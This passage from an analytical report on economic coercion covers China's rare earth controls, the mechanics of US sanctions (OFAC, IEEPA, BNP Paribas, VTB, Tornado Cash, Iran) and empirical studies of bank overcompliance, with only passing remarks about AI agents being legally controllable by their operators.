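Beijing got much better results this time. Setser recounts in *Weaponizing Interdependence* that China persuaded the Trump administration to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions, after China's own controls had threatened to shut down the American car industry. Beijing suspended the October measures for a year following a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. But Setser also writes that China had closed its market to American goods, expecting the farm states that sell there to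 push Washington towards a deal. He does not show how much each source of pressure contributed.

China's threat to impose new rare earth controls was still in place in late 2026. On 9 November, a day before its suspension of the controls was due to lapse, Beijing extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing of the first seven elements never stopped, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 24 November the commerce ministry also extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January. This second extension came a week after another Trump–Xi summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). A separate ban on selling dual-use goods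 to the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Such short extensions resemble the small instalments Schelling recommended for parties who cannot trust each other. If the United States breaks the bargain, China has given up only two months of restrictions. The drawback for China is that American manufacturers who cannot count on supplies beyond January have more reason to pay for alternatives.

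Drezner wrote in 2020 that the 2010 episode had weakened China's coercive power in the long run. The events of 2025 suggest that the damage was limited, or that China repaired it. But stronger institutions may not be the whole explanation. Although China's dominance of the market was roughly the same in both years, most other conditions were different. China's economy was far larger in 2025, electric vehicles had increased the demand for magnets, and the target was the United States instead of Japan.

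### How much the comparisons can prove

| Episode | What the actor wanted | Authority over the operators | Usable law and agencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force, 1992 | SWIFT's records | None | None of its own | SWIFT refused |
| US Treasury, after 2001 | SWIFT's records | Yes, helped by the Virginia site | Subpoenas | SWIFT complied |
| United States and EU, 2012 | Exclusion of Iranian banks | Yes | Sanctions powers on both sides | Banks cut off; relief became part of a deal |
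| United States and the internet | Data, and seldom exclusion | Yes | Strong for data, limited for exclusion | Wide surveillance, little exclusion |
| EU, from 2018 | Continued trade with Iran | Yes, over SWIFT | Weak | SWIFT cut banks off; INSTEX failed |
| China, 2010 | Release of a boat captain | Patchy | Informal instructions | Captain released; buyers adapted |
| China, 2025 | Lower tariffs, looser US export rules | Yes | Export law and licences | Washington gave ground on both |

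The actors in the table did best where they had both authority and usable law. This supports Farrell and Newman's theory, but seven episodes can fit several explanations, and four of the episodes involve the same company, SWIFT. Farrell and Newman called their study a plausibility probe, which is only a first check on whether a theory deserves a fuller test. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the cases "confirm the framework's expectations". "Plausibility probe" is the better description, especially given what SWIFT did in 2018.

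Market size is a rival explanation, since the United States, the EU and China are also the three largest economies. Newman responds in Wilson Quarterly that China and Japan have big markets too, yet in many areas lacked America's leverage over global networks. He adds that Europe gained regulatory power without any change in the size of the German, French and British stock markets, because one authority could now shut a firm out of all of them. This is a good argument that size is not enough, but it also shows why size matters, because a regulator that can close a whole continent's market is a bigger threat than one that can close a single country's. In the same interview, Newman says that states with big markets have options that Chad does not.

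Political will is harder to rule out. Drezner recounts that US Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions because they thought them counterproductive. America was also central to finance long before Washington exploited that position. Will can also produce institutions, as when China wrote its export laws over several years because it wanted to be able to use them. In a sudden crisis, a government has to make do with the laws and agencies it already has, but over a decade it can build new ones. Rogue employees and AI agents cannot legislate, so they cannot make up for missing institutions in this way.

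Drezner raises another problem for choosing cases. Companies and non-profits built many of the networks that states later exploited, and weaker countries joined because they saw little danger in them. Countries are warier of networks that a foreign state openly controls, such as Russia's gas pipelines, and Drezner suggests that this is why coercion has succeeded less often in energy and transport. A study that starts from established hubs will miss those that failed to grow because potential users were wary of the state behind them. Strong institutions may help a government exploit a hub while making it harder to attract users.

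He also doubts that a network position makes coercion more successful, though it makes attempts more likely because a state at the centre can act without allies and with little harm to itself. Success still depends on the usual conditions for sanctions, such as clear demands and whether another country will rescue the target. Setser argues that the financial sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine were among the strongest possible, yet did not stop the war because Russia could pay for it by selling oil. A target that can do without the hub's service has little reason to give in, however central the hub is.

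The criticism most relevant to actors without authority comes from Gjesvik (2022), who argues in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* that the theory assumes the companies running the hubs will do what states tell them. He compares two generations of transatlantic undersea cables. A consortium of 48 telecoms providers, many of them wholly or partly state-owned, built the TAT-14 cable, which closed in December 2020. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon have funded many of its successors. The new network looks about as centralised as the old one, but Gjesvik finds that its owners are better able to resist governments. He argues that how far a state gets its way depends on its power over the company, whether the two want the same things, how the equipment works and whether the company regards the demand as legitimate.

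Farrell and Newman replied to earlier critics in a 2021 chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion: A Research Agenda*. According to Gjesvik, they acknowledge there that their original framework did not really account for the independence of private actors. This concession makes their first condition a matter of degree. A government may have clear legal authority over an operator and still have to bargain for its cooperation, as authorities seeking SWIFT's records found in the 1990s.

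## What laws, staffing and case files show about the United States sanctions system

On 14 September 2026 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, changed its list entry for VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, to warn foreign banks that they could lose their access to dollars by dealing with VTB. OFAC acted under a 1977 law, an emergency President Clinton declared in 1995 and an order President Trump signed in 2020. VTB has been under some form of US sanctions since 2014, so its file shows most of the stages a sanction goes through.

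### From an emergency law to a name on a list

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. Once a president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the act lets the president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. *Economic Sanctions* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that the president uses this power by issuing executive orders and must report to Congress on what the government does under them. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is routine, and the emergency Clinton declared over Iran is now more than 30 years old.

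An executive order usually describes a class of targets and leaves the Treasury to name them. Executive Order 13902, which Trump signed in January 2020, covers anyone who operates in certain sectors of Iran's economy and allows the Treasury to add sectors without a vote in Congress. The Treasury added finance that October. It added digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping on a single day in August 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*).

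OFAC's investigators then assemble the case against a target. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Anti-Money Laundering/Terrorist Financing* (2024), they need only "reason to believe" that the target meets the criteria in the order, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. They set out the evidence in a memorandum, and officials rate the likely impact of a sanction as low, moderate or high. OFAC's managers and lawyers review the file, the Justice Department checks whether it is legally sound, and the State Department usually comments. OFAC's director, or sometimes the Treasury Secretary, gives final approval, and OFAC designates the target by publishing its name.

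The U.S. Department of the Treasury designated VTB on the grounds that the bank had opened offices in Iran, set up accounts with sanctioned Iranian banks and built a system for settling trade in rials and roubles, according to Al-Monitor's *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (2026). Evidence from one case can help with another. An earlier Treasury release about other targets had described an Iranian bank employee who arranged currency conversions with VTB.

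The inspector general's auditors examined 81 decisions that OFAC made between July 2017 and April 2018 in its Ukraine- and Russia-related programme. Of these, 44 led to a designation and 25 did not, while 12 were reviews of whether to remove somebody already listed. The auditors concluded that the programme complied with the law and that the right officials had approved the decisions, but investigators had left some files without signatures or records of review. The 25 cases without a designation suggest that the review is more than a formality, although officials may have dropped some for diplomatic reasons. The gaps matter because the government relies on the evidence memorandum if a target sues.

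### What a designation requires of everyone else

Once OFAC publishes a target's name, any American bank holding the target's property must block it and report it to OFAC. The target still owns the property but cannot use it. American companies and individuals must also stop nearly all dealings with the target.

The duty to block extends to companies that OFAC has never named. Under the 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if one or more blocked parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked investor holds 30% of a shipping firm and another holds 20%, a bank has to block the firm. If a blocked investor owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, the rule covers both, even though the investor's economic stake in the second is only 25%. A company in which blocked parties hold 49% is not blocked, even if one of them runs it, unless OFAC lists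 it separately.

OFAC can impose civil penalties on the basis of strict liability, so it doesn't have to prove that the offender knew about the violation. After the 2025 inflation adjustment, the maximum under IEEPA was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. The yearly totals depend heavily on a few large cases. Penalties came to about $1.5 billion in 2023, mostly from settlements with British American Tobacco and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and to about $49 million in 2024. Enforcement picked up again in 2025, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Episode 389 — Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement*. That year OFAC fined GVA Capital, a Californian investment firm, $216 million for managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's money.

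Licences permit transactions that sanctions would otherwise prohibit. A general licence permits a type of transaction for everyone it covers, while a specific licence permits a named applicant to carry out a particular deal. OFAC is usually free to refuse a licence, and it can also withdraw permission gradually. When it suspended several Iran licences in August 2026, including one for personal remittances, it gave people until 8 September to wind down their dealings, according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis, *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

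### Why a dollar payment comes under American law

Suppose a company in Sudan that banks in Geneva owes a trader in Singapore $10 million. The Geneva bank keeps its dollars with a correspondent bank in New York, which makes dollar payments on its behalf. The Geneva bank asks the New York bank to debit its account and pay the trader's bank, which keeps its own dollars at another American bank. Neither the company nor the trader has any business in the United States, but the money moves between accounts at American banks.

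That gives the United States jurisdiction, because its sanctions cover transactions that merely pass through the country. If the Geneva bank hides the Sudanese company's name, the New York bank will break the law without knowing it. The Geneva bank is then liable too, because foreigners may not cause Americans to violate sanctions.

Secondary sanctions threaten foreign parties with penalties for dealing with a sanctioned target, even if the payment is in roubles and no American bank takes part. The usual penalty for a bank is to lose its correspondent accounts in the United States. Because Washington can order American banks to close these accounts, it can press a foreign bank to drop a customer even though it cannot order the bank to do so.

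### BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, received the largest sanctions penalty so far. Between 2004 and 2012 it moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned customers, as it admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2014. About $6.4 billion of this was for Sudan, $1.7 billion for Cuba and over $650 million for Iran.

Sudan had come to depend on the bank's Geneva office, which by 2006 managed letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment for traded goods) covering about a quarter of the country's exports and a fifth of its imports. Most were in dollars, so the payments had to clear in New York, where American banks would have blocked them if they had seen who was paying.

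BNP's staff hid the role of sanctioned parties by leaving their names out of payment messages and by routing money through nine regional banks outside Sudan. Money moved from a Sudanese bank's account in Geneva to a regional bank's account in the same office, where no American could see the transfer. The regional bank then sent the dollars through New York in its own name, often a day or two later to make the two transfers harder to match.

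In 2005 a senior compliance officer warned in writing that the arrangement amounted to circumventing the American embargo. When compliance staff raised the matter with executives that September, one executive dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

BNP pleaded guilty to federal and New York state charges in the summer of 2014 and agreed to pay about $8.97 billion. The federal judgment required it to forfeit $8.83 billion, roughly the value of the illegal transactions, and pay a $140 million fine. State prosecutors and regulators received parts of the total. OFAC's settlement was $964 million, which it treated as paid through the other penalties. New York's financial regulator also required 13 employees to leave and barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars through its New York branch for a year.

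President Hollande of France raised the BNP case with President Obama, who replied that he did not interfere in prosecutions. The bank then paid more than its entire profit for 2013. It could have fought the charges, but if convicted at trial it might have lost its New York licence, and an international bank can hardly do business without dollars. France had jurisdiction over BNP's headquarters and a strong interest in protecting the bank, but could not offer it another way to clear dollars.

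The case also exposes a weakness of the hub position, which gave the American banks a good view of the payments but not of the earlier transfer in Geneva. The scheme worked for years because the banks could block only what they could see. Prosecutors established what had happened only because they had the power to demand documents and the bank had too much to lose to refuse.

### Leaving the list

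Targets can petition OFAC for removal from its sanctions list, and OFAC sometimes agrees. In April 2024 it removed VTB's former German arm, VTB Bank Europe, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2024).

OFAC struck a clearer bargain over Rusal, the Russian aluminium producer. It listed the company in April 2018 because the oligarch Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Aluminium prices jumped, and OFAC issued licences that let customers keep trading with Rusal while it negotiated. It removed Rusal and its parent company, En+, in January 2019, after Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to below 50% and give up control of the board. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. The demand was specific and easy to verify, and OFAC could renew the licences a few weeks or months at a time as the talks advanced. But the disruption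 to aluminium markets also gave Washington a reason to settle.

Removals are much less common than designations. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), a count by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the second Trump administration removed 38 people and organisations listed under Russia-related powers in its first year, about as many as the Biden administration removed in an average year. The State and Treasury departments had by then designated over 6,000 under those powers. A target might therefore reasonably doubt that compliance would get it off the list.

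### A small office that relies on other people's staff

OFAC is small for what it does. GAO reported that Congress had authorised 261 full-time posts there in 2019. Its budget had grown by 58% over five years, but its vacancy rate ranged from 6% to 26%. OFAC blamed competition from other agencies and private employers, and slow security clearances. The State Department's main sanctions unit had 21 authorised posts at the start of fiscal 2020, and more than half were vacant. These figures predate the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, after which agencies received extra money for sanctions work.

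The number of designations depends on more than the number of staff. CNAS counted 3,135 people and organisations added to the main sanctions list in 2024 and 1,764 in 2025. Iran replaced Russia as the chief target and accounted for about half of OFAC's designations in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update*. CNAS attributes 612 designations that year to the Trump administration's Iran campaign. Of these, 470 were not Iranian, so the campaign mostly targeted Iran's helpers in other countries.

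A few hundred officials can run the sanctions system because banks and other companies do most of the enforcement. These companies screen customers and trace shareholders at their own expense, and they can be fined for missing a name. When OFAC publishes a name, thousands of institutions enforce the block, which is probably the most important thing that legal authority adds to a position at a hub.

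The effects of the sanctions are harder to determine. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) criticised the agencies for setting no measurable targets. GAO estimated that Russia's economic growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than it would have been without that year's events, which included the war itself as well as the sanctions. The differences in 2023 and 2024 were not statistically significant.

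### Operation Economic Outcast

The current campaign against Iran tests the sanctions system under conditions unusually favourable to Washington. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports in April. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says its Economic Fury campaign led to the freezing of nearly half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian government. On 24 August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched a later campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, with nearly 60 designations on the first day.

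Debevoise observed a week later that the campaign relied less on new sanctions than on threats against third countries. American officials were giving foreign governments deadlines for closing particular Iranian operations, and Bessent wanted every branch of Iran's Bank Melli shut. On 28 August the Treasury proposed cutting off five United Arab Emirates branches of the Egyptian bank Banque Misr from American correspondent accounts. It had identified more than 100 suspected Iranian front companies that had moved about $1.8 billion through the branches since January 2024. The public had until 1 October to comment, so for several weeks the threat was public but not yet in force.

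The next bank was VTB, which held nearly 20% of Russia's banking assets when the United States blocked its assets in February 2022, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Blocking Sanctions on VTB Bank and Other Major Russian Financial Institutions*. The United States had already restricted VTB's access to American finance in 2014, and it added a further Russia-related designation in January 2025. VTB had little left to lose in the United States after losing access to the dollar, so the later Iran-related designation was aimed mostly at its partners. OFAC added a Tehran address, a reference to the Iran order and a warning about secondary sanctions to VTB's entry, according to its *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026). The old entry already carried such warnings under the Russia programme, so the designation added a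 second legal ground for punishing partners who were already at risk.

The Treasury has since targeted smaller participants, including over two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals in November (*Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*). Shalal (2026) reported in *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* that by 2 December the operation had led to sanctions on 185 entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels, and that the total since February 2025 had reached 1,700. Bessent credited the operation with halting Iran's oil trade and driving its currency to a record low, while Iran's foreign ministry called the measures a "crime against humanity".

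The Treasury's actions are not the only plausible cause of the currency's fall. Iran was also at war, and a naval blockade can stop oil exports without help from banks. The pressure had not ended the dispute by December, when officials were still promising more measures. The demands on other countries were precise enough for them to know how to comply, but the terms for Iran were vaguer. The Treasury offered Iran "a path to reintegration with the global economy" without specifying which steps would lift which sanctions.

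### Where courts have set limits

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected Deripaska's challenge to his designation in 2022. In 2011 another appeals court ruled that OFAC had violated the constitutional rights of an Islamic charity in Oregon by freezing its assets without a warrant and giving it too little notice of the reasons. The court still upheld the charity's designation.

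Companies have had some success challenging penalties in court. OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million in 2017 over contracts with the Russian oil company Rosneft, which was not itself blocked, because Rosneft's blocked chief executive had signed them. A federal judge in Texas threw out the fine in 2019, ruling that OFAC had not given Exxon fair notice that his signature was a problem. The right to free speech also limits sanctions. In July 2025, a judge in Maine barred the Trump administration from punishing two American human rights advocates for working with the office of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, whom the administration had sanctioned.

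In the most prominent recent ruling on IEEPA, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority answered that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that it made little sense to let a president ban imports altogether but not charge a small duty on them.

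Both sides of the disagreement accepted the power to ban, on which ordinary sanctions depend. IEEPA expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions, so designations such as VTB's remain legally secure. The ruling removed one newer tool. In 2025 the administration had used IEEPA to impose what CNAS calls "secondary tariffs" on India for buying Russian oil. A president who wants to penalise a country's trade in this way now needs a different statute. The ruling may also encourage judges to read the rest of IEEPA more closely, as one appeals court had already done.

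### Tornado Cash, or sanctions on software without an owner

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and keep a secret code. They later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change or stop the pools' core code.

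OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Immediately afterward, Circle, which issues a dollar-backed cryptocurrency, froze its coins at the listed addresses, and GitHub took down the project's code. But the service's pools kept running because nobody could carry out an order to stop them.

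Six Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury argued that "property" should be read broadly and treated the people behind Tornado Cash as an organisation that profited from the code. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the ability to exclude others. Since nobody could stop anyone else from using the unchangeable code, it was not property and OFAC could not block it. The judges acknowledged the danger of such technology but left it to Congress to update the law. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

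The decision binds courts in only three states and covers only code that nobody can alter. It also left the developers open to prosecution. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

An AI agent that runs on a company's servers is in a very different legal position from Tornado Cash, because the company can alter the agent or switch it off, and the government can order the company to do so. An agent that nobody could stop would be closer to Tornado Cash. It would be hard to sanction directly, but the government could still act against the people and companies that dealt with it.

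### The system and the working list

The sanctions system supplies four of the five items on the working list, and the fifth comes from the rest of the state.

| Item | What supplies it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the operator | IEEPA, executive orders and the need to clear dollars at American banks | Tornado Cash had no operator to command |
| Knowledge of whom to target | OFAC's investigators, intelligence agencies and reports from banks | BNP hid its customers' names for years |
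| Power to punish evasion | Strict liability, prosecution and loss of correspondent accounts | Weak against banks already cut off from the dollar, such as VTB |
| Ability to promise and deliver relief | Licences and removal from the list | Few removals; a later president can reverse them |
| Protection against retaliation | Armed forces, diplomacy and the size of the economy | Iran and China have both hit back |

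Iran responded to the military attack and the economic pressure by striking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which OFAC cannot stop. China's response was more effective. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department applied its own version of the 50 percent rule to export controls. According to one estimate cited by CNAS, this could have raised the number of restricted Chinese companies and individuals from about 1,300 to over 20,000. Beijing retaliated in October by announcing rare earth controls, and within weeks Washington agreed to suspend the rule.

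## What trade, lending and payments data show about firms that obey beyond the law

Suppose a bank in Vienna earns $200,000 a year from a timber exporter in Kyrgyzstan. The exporter is on no sanctions list, and the bank may lawfully serve it. But some of the exporter's customers are Russian, and the bank cannot be certain who owns all of them. The bank's dollar business, which is worth $2 billion to it, depends on its account with a correspondent bank in New York.

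### One bank's decision

Primary sanctions apply within the sanctioning country's own jurisdiction, so American ones would cover a dollar payment from the Vienna bank to a blocked company. Under secondary sanctions, the bank could lose its New York account even if it paid that company in euros. Neither kind requires the bank to drop the timber exporter. Dropping it anyway because the business might carry a sanctions risk is overcompliance, which bankers often call de-risking.

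Let π be the yearly profit from the client, *c* the yearly cost of checking that its business is lawful, *p* the yearly chance that serving it costs the bank its dollar access, and *L* what that access is worth. The bank gains from keeping the client only if

π − *c* > *pL*

If checking cost nothing, the bank would do better to drop the exporter once *p* exceeded 1 in 10,000. If lawyers and investigators cost $150,000 a year, the threshold would fall to 1 in 40,000. Nobody can estimate such a small risk with confidence, so a cautious compliance officer will probably drop the exporter, even if the US Treasury doesn't know it exists. A client that brought in $20 million a year would be worth keeping at a risk of nearly 1 in 100, so overcompliance should affect small customers most.

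### Penalties and the firms that did not pay them

If banks and traders reason in this way, an American penalty against one firm should make others more cautious. Early and Peterson (2024) tested this in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, using trade between countries under US sanctions and third countries from 2003 to 2015. They found that American enforcement was associated with significant declines in this trade, even when the penalised firm came from neither trading country. A fine on a Dutch company might, for example, precede a fall in trade between Brazil and Iran.

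Diplomacy could explain part of this correlation, since Washington may fine more violators when it is also pressing foreign governments to stop trading with the target. But it is hard to see why fines on outsiders would matter if firms only did what the law required of them.

The fear seems out of proportion to the usual fine. *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, a Bank of Finland discussion paper by Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026), reports that OFAC penalised ten financial companies in 2022 and that nine of them paid less than $750,000. It compares the average fine of $3.3 million with the $11.1 million that the average American financial company spent on compliance. The gap is much wider than this suggests, because nearly all companies paid no fine. The fines averaged about $8,000 across the 4,136 institutions used to calculate average spending. However, that spending also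 covers rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, so sanctions account for only part of it.

Damage to a firm's reputation might make up the difference. To test this, Berkowitz and colleagues studied share prices around 74 penalty announcements against listed financial firms between 2003 and 2023. They looked at how each firm's shares had moved with the market in the past to predict how they would have moved without the announcement. They counted any loss beyond the fine as reputational.

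They found no such loss across the whole sample. They then split the announcements by how often Americans had searched Google for "OFAC" in the month before. There was still no loss when searches were rare, but when searches were frequent, firms with larger fines lost 1.9 times the fine from two trading days before the announcement to two trading days after, and 6.2 times the fine over nine days.

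Even the larger figure is a small sum. The average fine in the main sample was 0.002% of a firm's market value, and 6.2 times that would be about $12 million for a bank worth $100 billion. The result is also based on only 22 firms with larger fines. Reputation may matter to a particular firm in a particular month, but it doesn't look like enough reason to abandon whole countries.

Rare and enormous penalties are a better explanation, because in the Vienna bank's calculation a very large *L* can make up for a very small *p*. Berkowitz and colleagues left three penalties, against Lloyds, ING and HSBC, out of their main sample. Those three averaged 1.75% of market value, nearly 900 times the average of the rest. According to Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?*, the average settlement grew 400-fold between 2002 and 2019, and banks cut ties with entire countries because they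 feared penalties like the nearly $9 billion BNP Paribas paid. Olson (2026), summarising work by Keith Preble and Bryan Early, reports that OFAC deters more per case by pursuing such "whales" than by pursuing many small violators.

### Moving business to another country

German data show what happens when the same banking group faces different enforcement in different places. Banks in Germany must report their foreign assets to the Bundesbank each month by country, listing those of their foreign branches and subsidiaries separately. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses these reports to study eleven episodes of financial sanctions between 2002 and 2015. It compares how banks' positions changed in sanctioned countries and elsewhere, allowing for changes in each bank's overall lending and each country's demand for credit.

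Banks in Germany cut their positions in sanctioned countries by 38%, while their foreign affiliates on average made no significant change. Affiliates in countries that belong to the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, reduced their positions by 27%, but those in other countries increased theirs by 66%. This difference appeared when the EU imposed sanctions alone, but was not identifiable when the United Nations imposed them.

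The affiliates outside the Task Force replaced little of the lost business. At the end of 2015 they held only 2.6% of the assets that German banks' foreign affiliates owned in sanctioned countries. *Financial sanctions*, a later article by the same economists in The Conversation, reports increases of 95% for affiliates outside the Task Force and 151% for those in countries on its blacklist, but both are relative to German banks in member countries. If a bank at home cut its lending from 100 to 50 while an affiliate's lending fell from 100 to 97.5, the affiliate would show a relative increase of 95%.

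The reports do not identify borrowers, so Efing and colleagues could not separate overcompliance from obedience to the law. EU sanctions usually freeze the assets of a limited number of people and companies, which suggests that banks also gave up a lot of lawful business, although a few targets can make up much of a small country's economy. Without knowing the borrowers, Efing and colleagues also could not tell whether the affiliates broke the law. They think the banking groups may have moved lawful business to places with lighter paperwork. German parents tended to send more money to affiliates that had begun dealing with sanctioned countries, which supports this explanation, but the result rests on only six years of data.

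### Moving business to another currency

Banks can also avoid American enforcement by using a different currency. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU restricted new long-term finance for a few large Russian companies. Most Russian firms could still borrow, and the sanctions did not mention currencies. Yet between 2014 and 2021 the dollar's share of cross-border bank claims on Russia fell from about 65% to 25%, while the euro's share rose from about 20% to 45%.

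*Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025; working paper revised June 2026) attributes the shift to the way dollar payments settle. In its example, a Chinese bank lends dollars to an unsanctioned Russian firm, and the interest and repayments have to pass through an American correspondent bank, perhaps for years. If the correspondent bank becomes nervous, it may refuse a payment even though the borrower has the money and both sides have obeyed the law. By early 2015, London lawyers were seeing more loan contracts with Russian borrowers that allowed a switch of currency.

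Garofalo and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they found from company accounts that all the growth in euro borrowing came from Russian firms not under sanctions, so evasion by sanctioned firms cannot explain it.

They then used confidential records on all banks resident in the United Kingdom to separate the effect of a bank's home country from that of the currency. Banks with parents in sanctioning countries cut their claims on Russia by about half relative to other banks. But both groups moved away from the dollar to a similar extent, with euro claims growing by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 relative to dollar claims.

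Finally, they found that in syndicated loans, where several lenders finance one borrower, the same Russian borrower paid about 0.55 percentage points more for a dollar loan than for a comparable euro loan, or $550,000 a year on $100 million. This helps answer the objection that Russian borrowers were themselves abandoning the dollar, because a fall in their demand should have made dollar loans cheaper. The higher price suggests that lenders wanted compensation for a risk, although some borrowers probably had their own reasons to switch.

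The contrast between the dollar and the euro supports Farrell and Newman's second condition better than most of their own cases do. The euro also has a centralised payment system, and the EU had sanctioned nearly the same Russian companies as the US. But the EU does not claim jurisdiction over foreigners just because they pay in euros, and it leaves enforcement to its member states. The law and the agency behind the dollar system gave lenders much more to fear from lending in dollars than in euros.

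Enforcement also weakened the position it relied on. Garofalo and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies could control nearly 100% of claims on Russia before 2014, but about 74% at the end of 2021. These were claims that their own banks held or that were in dollars.

### Correspondent banks that walk away

The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were much broader. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) combines records of correspondent relationships with American, EU and British sanctions lists since 2021, and compares banks that came under sanctions with banks in the same country that did not.

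According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, 87% of the banks that the United States sanctioned had a correspondent for dollar payments before they were listed, and only 28% did afterwards. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. These percentages leave out banks that reported no correspondents, so they may understate the damage.

Sanctioned banks also lost correspondents in yuan, even though China had not joined the sanctions. Many kept some access to dollars through banks in third countries, but their payments typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Each extra step adds cost, delay and another compliance check.

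In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks lost links to the dollar, euro and pound, although they might have been expected to pick up their sanctioned neighbours' business. This is the clearest evidence of overcompliance in any of these studies, because the banks were not on the sanctions lists, though some correspondents may have left because war and sanctions had made business in these countries less attractive. It also complicates the main comparison, because if unsanctioned banks were losing links too, the gap between the two groups understates what sanctions did to the targets.

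Many of these unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan. In 2021 the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to banks abroad almost never used the yuan. By 2025 it did in about 20% of cases, more than used the dollar alone. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point, so there was no general move away from the dollar.

Overcompliance makes it harder for lawful customers to find a bank without necessarily stopping the people Washington wants to stop. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to which about $9 billion of Iranian funds passed through American correspondent accounts in 2024. The money reached the United States indirectly, through foreign companies and banks. American banks can turn away an honest Kyrgyz client over its stated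 nationality and still handle Iranian money, because front companies hide their owners' nationality.

The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether third parties withdraw or find another way to do business. Early and Peterson observed less trade, while some German affiliates lent more and lenders to Russia switched to euros. This is partly because the studies measured different things. Trade can fall overall even as some lenders profit from business that others give up. The alternatives also changed over time. Lenders could use the euro to avoid American enforcement after 2014, but after 2022 the EU was cutting off many of the same banks as the United States.

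### Judges without credit cards

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court, which sits in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States is not a member and objected to the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials. By the end of the year the US government had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors.

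Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, according to the Associated Press article *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*. Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. American companies are barred from providing services to people on the U.S. sanctions list, so these losses may involve no overcompliance.

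Other companies appear to have gone further than the sanctions required. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* describes a report by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, in which officials said banks outside the United States had closed their accounts. Khan said a bank froze his former wife's account after he sent her money for their children. Another judge, Beti Hohler, said Amazon suspended the accounts of a friend who had sent her a Christmas present. The sanctions named neither the former wife nor the friend.

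These accounts come from people with good reason to publicise the harm, and even they cannot always tell what caused it. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, told the Associated Press that she is never sure whether a refused card is "just a glitch" or the result of the sanction. The cases show how far some companies went but, unlike the banking data, not how common this was.

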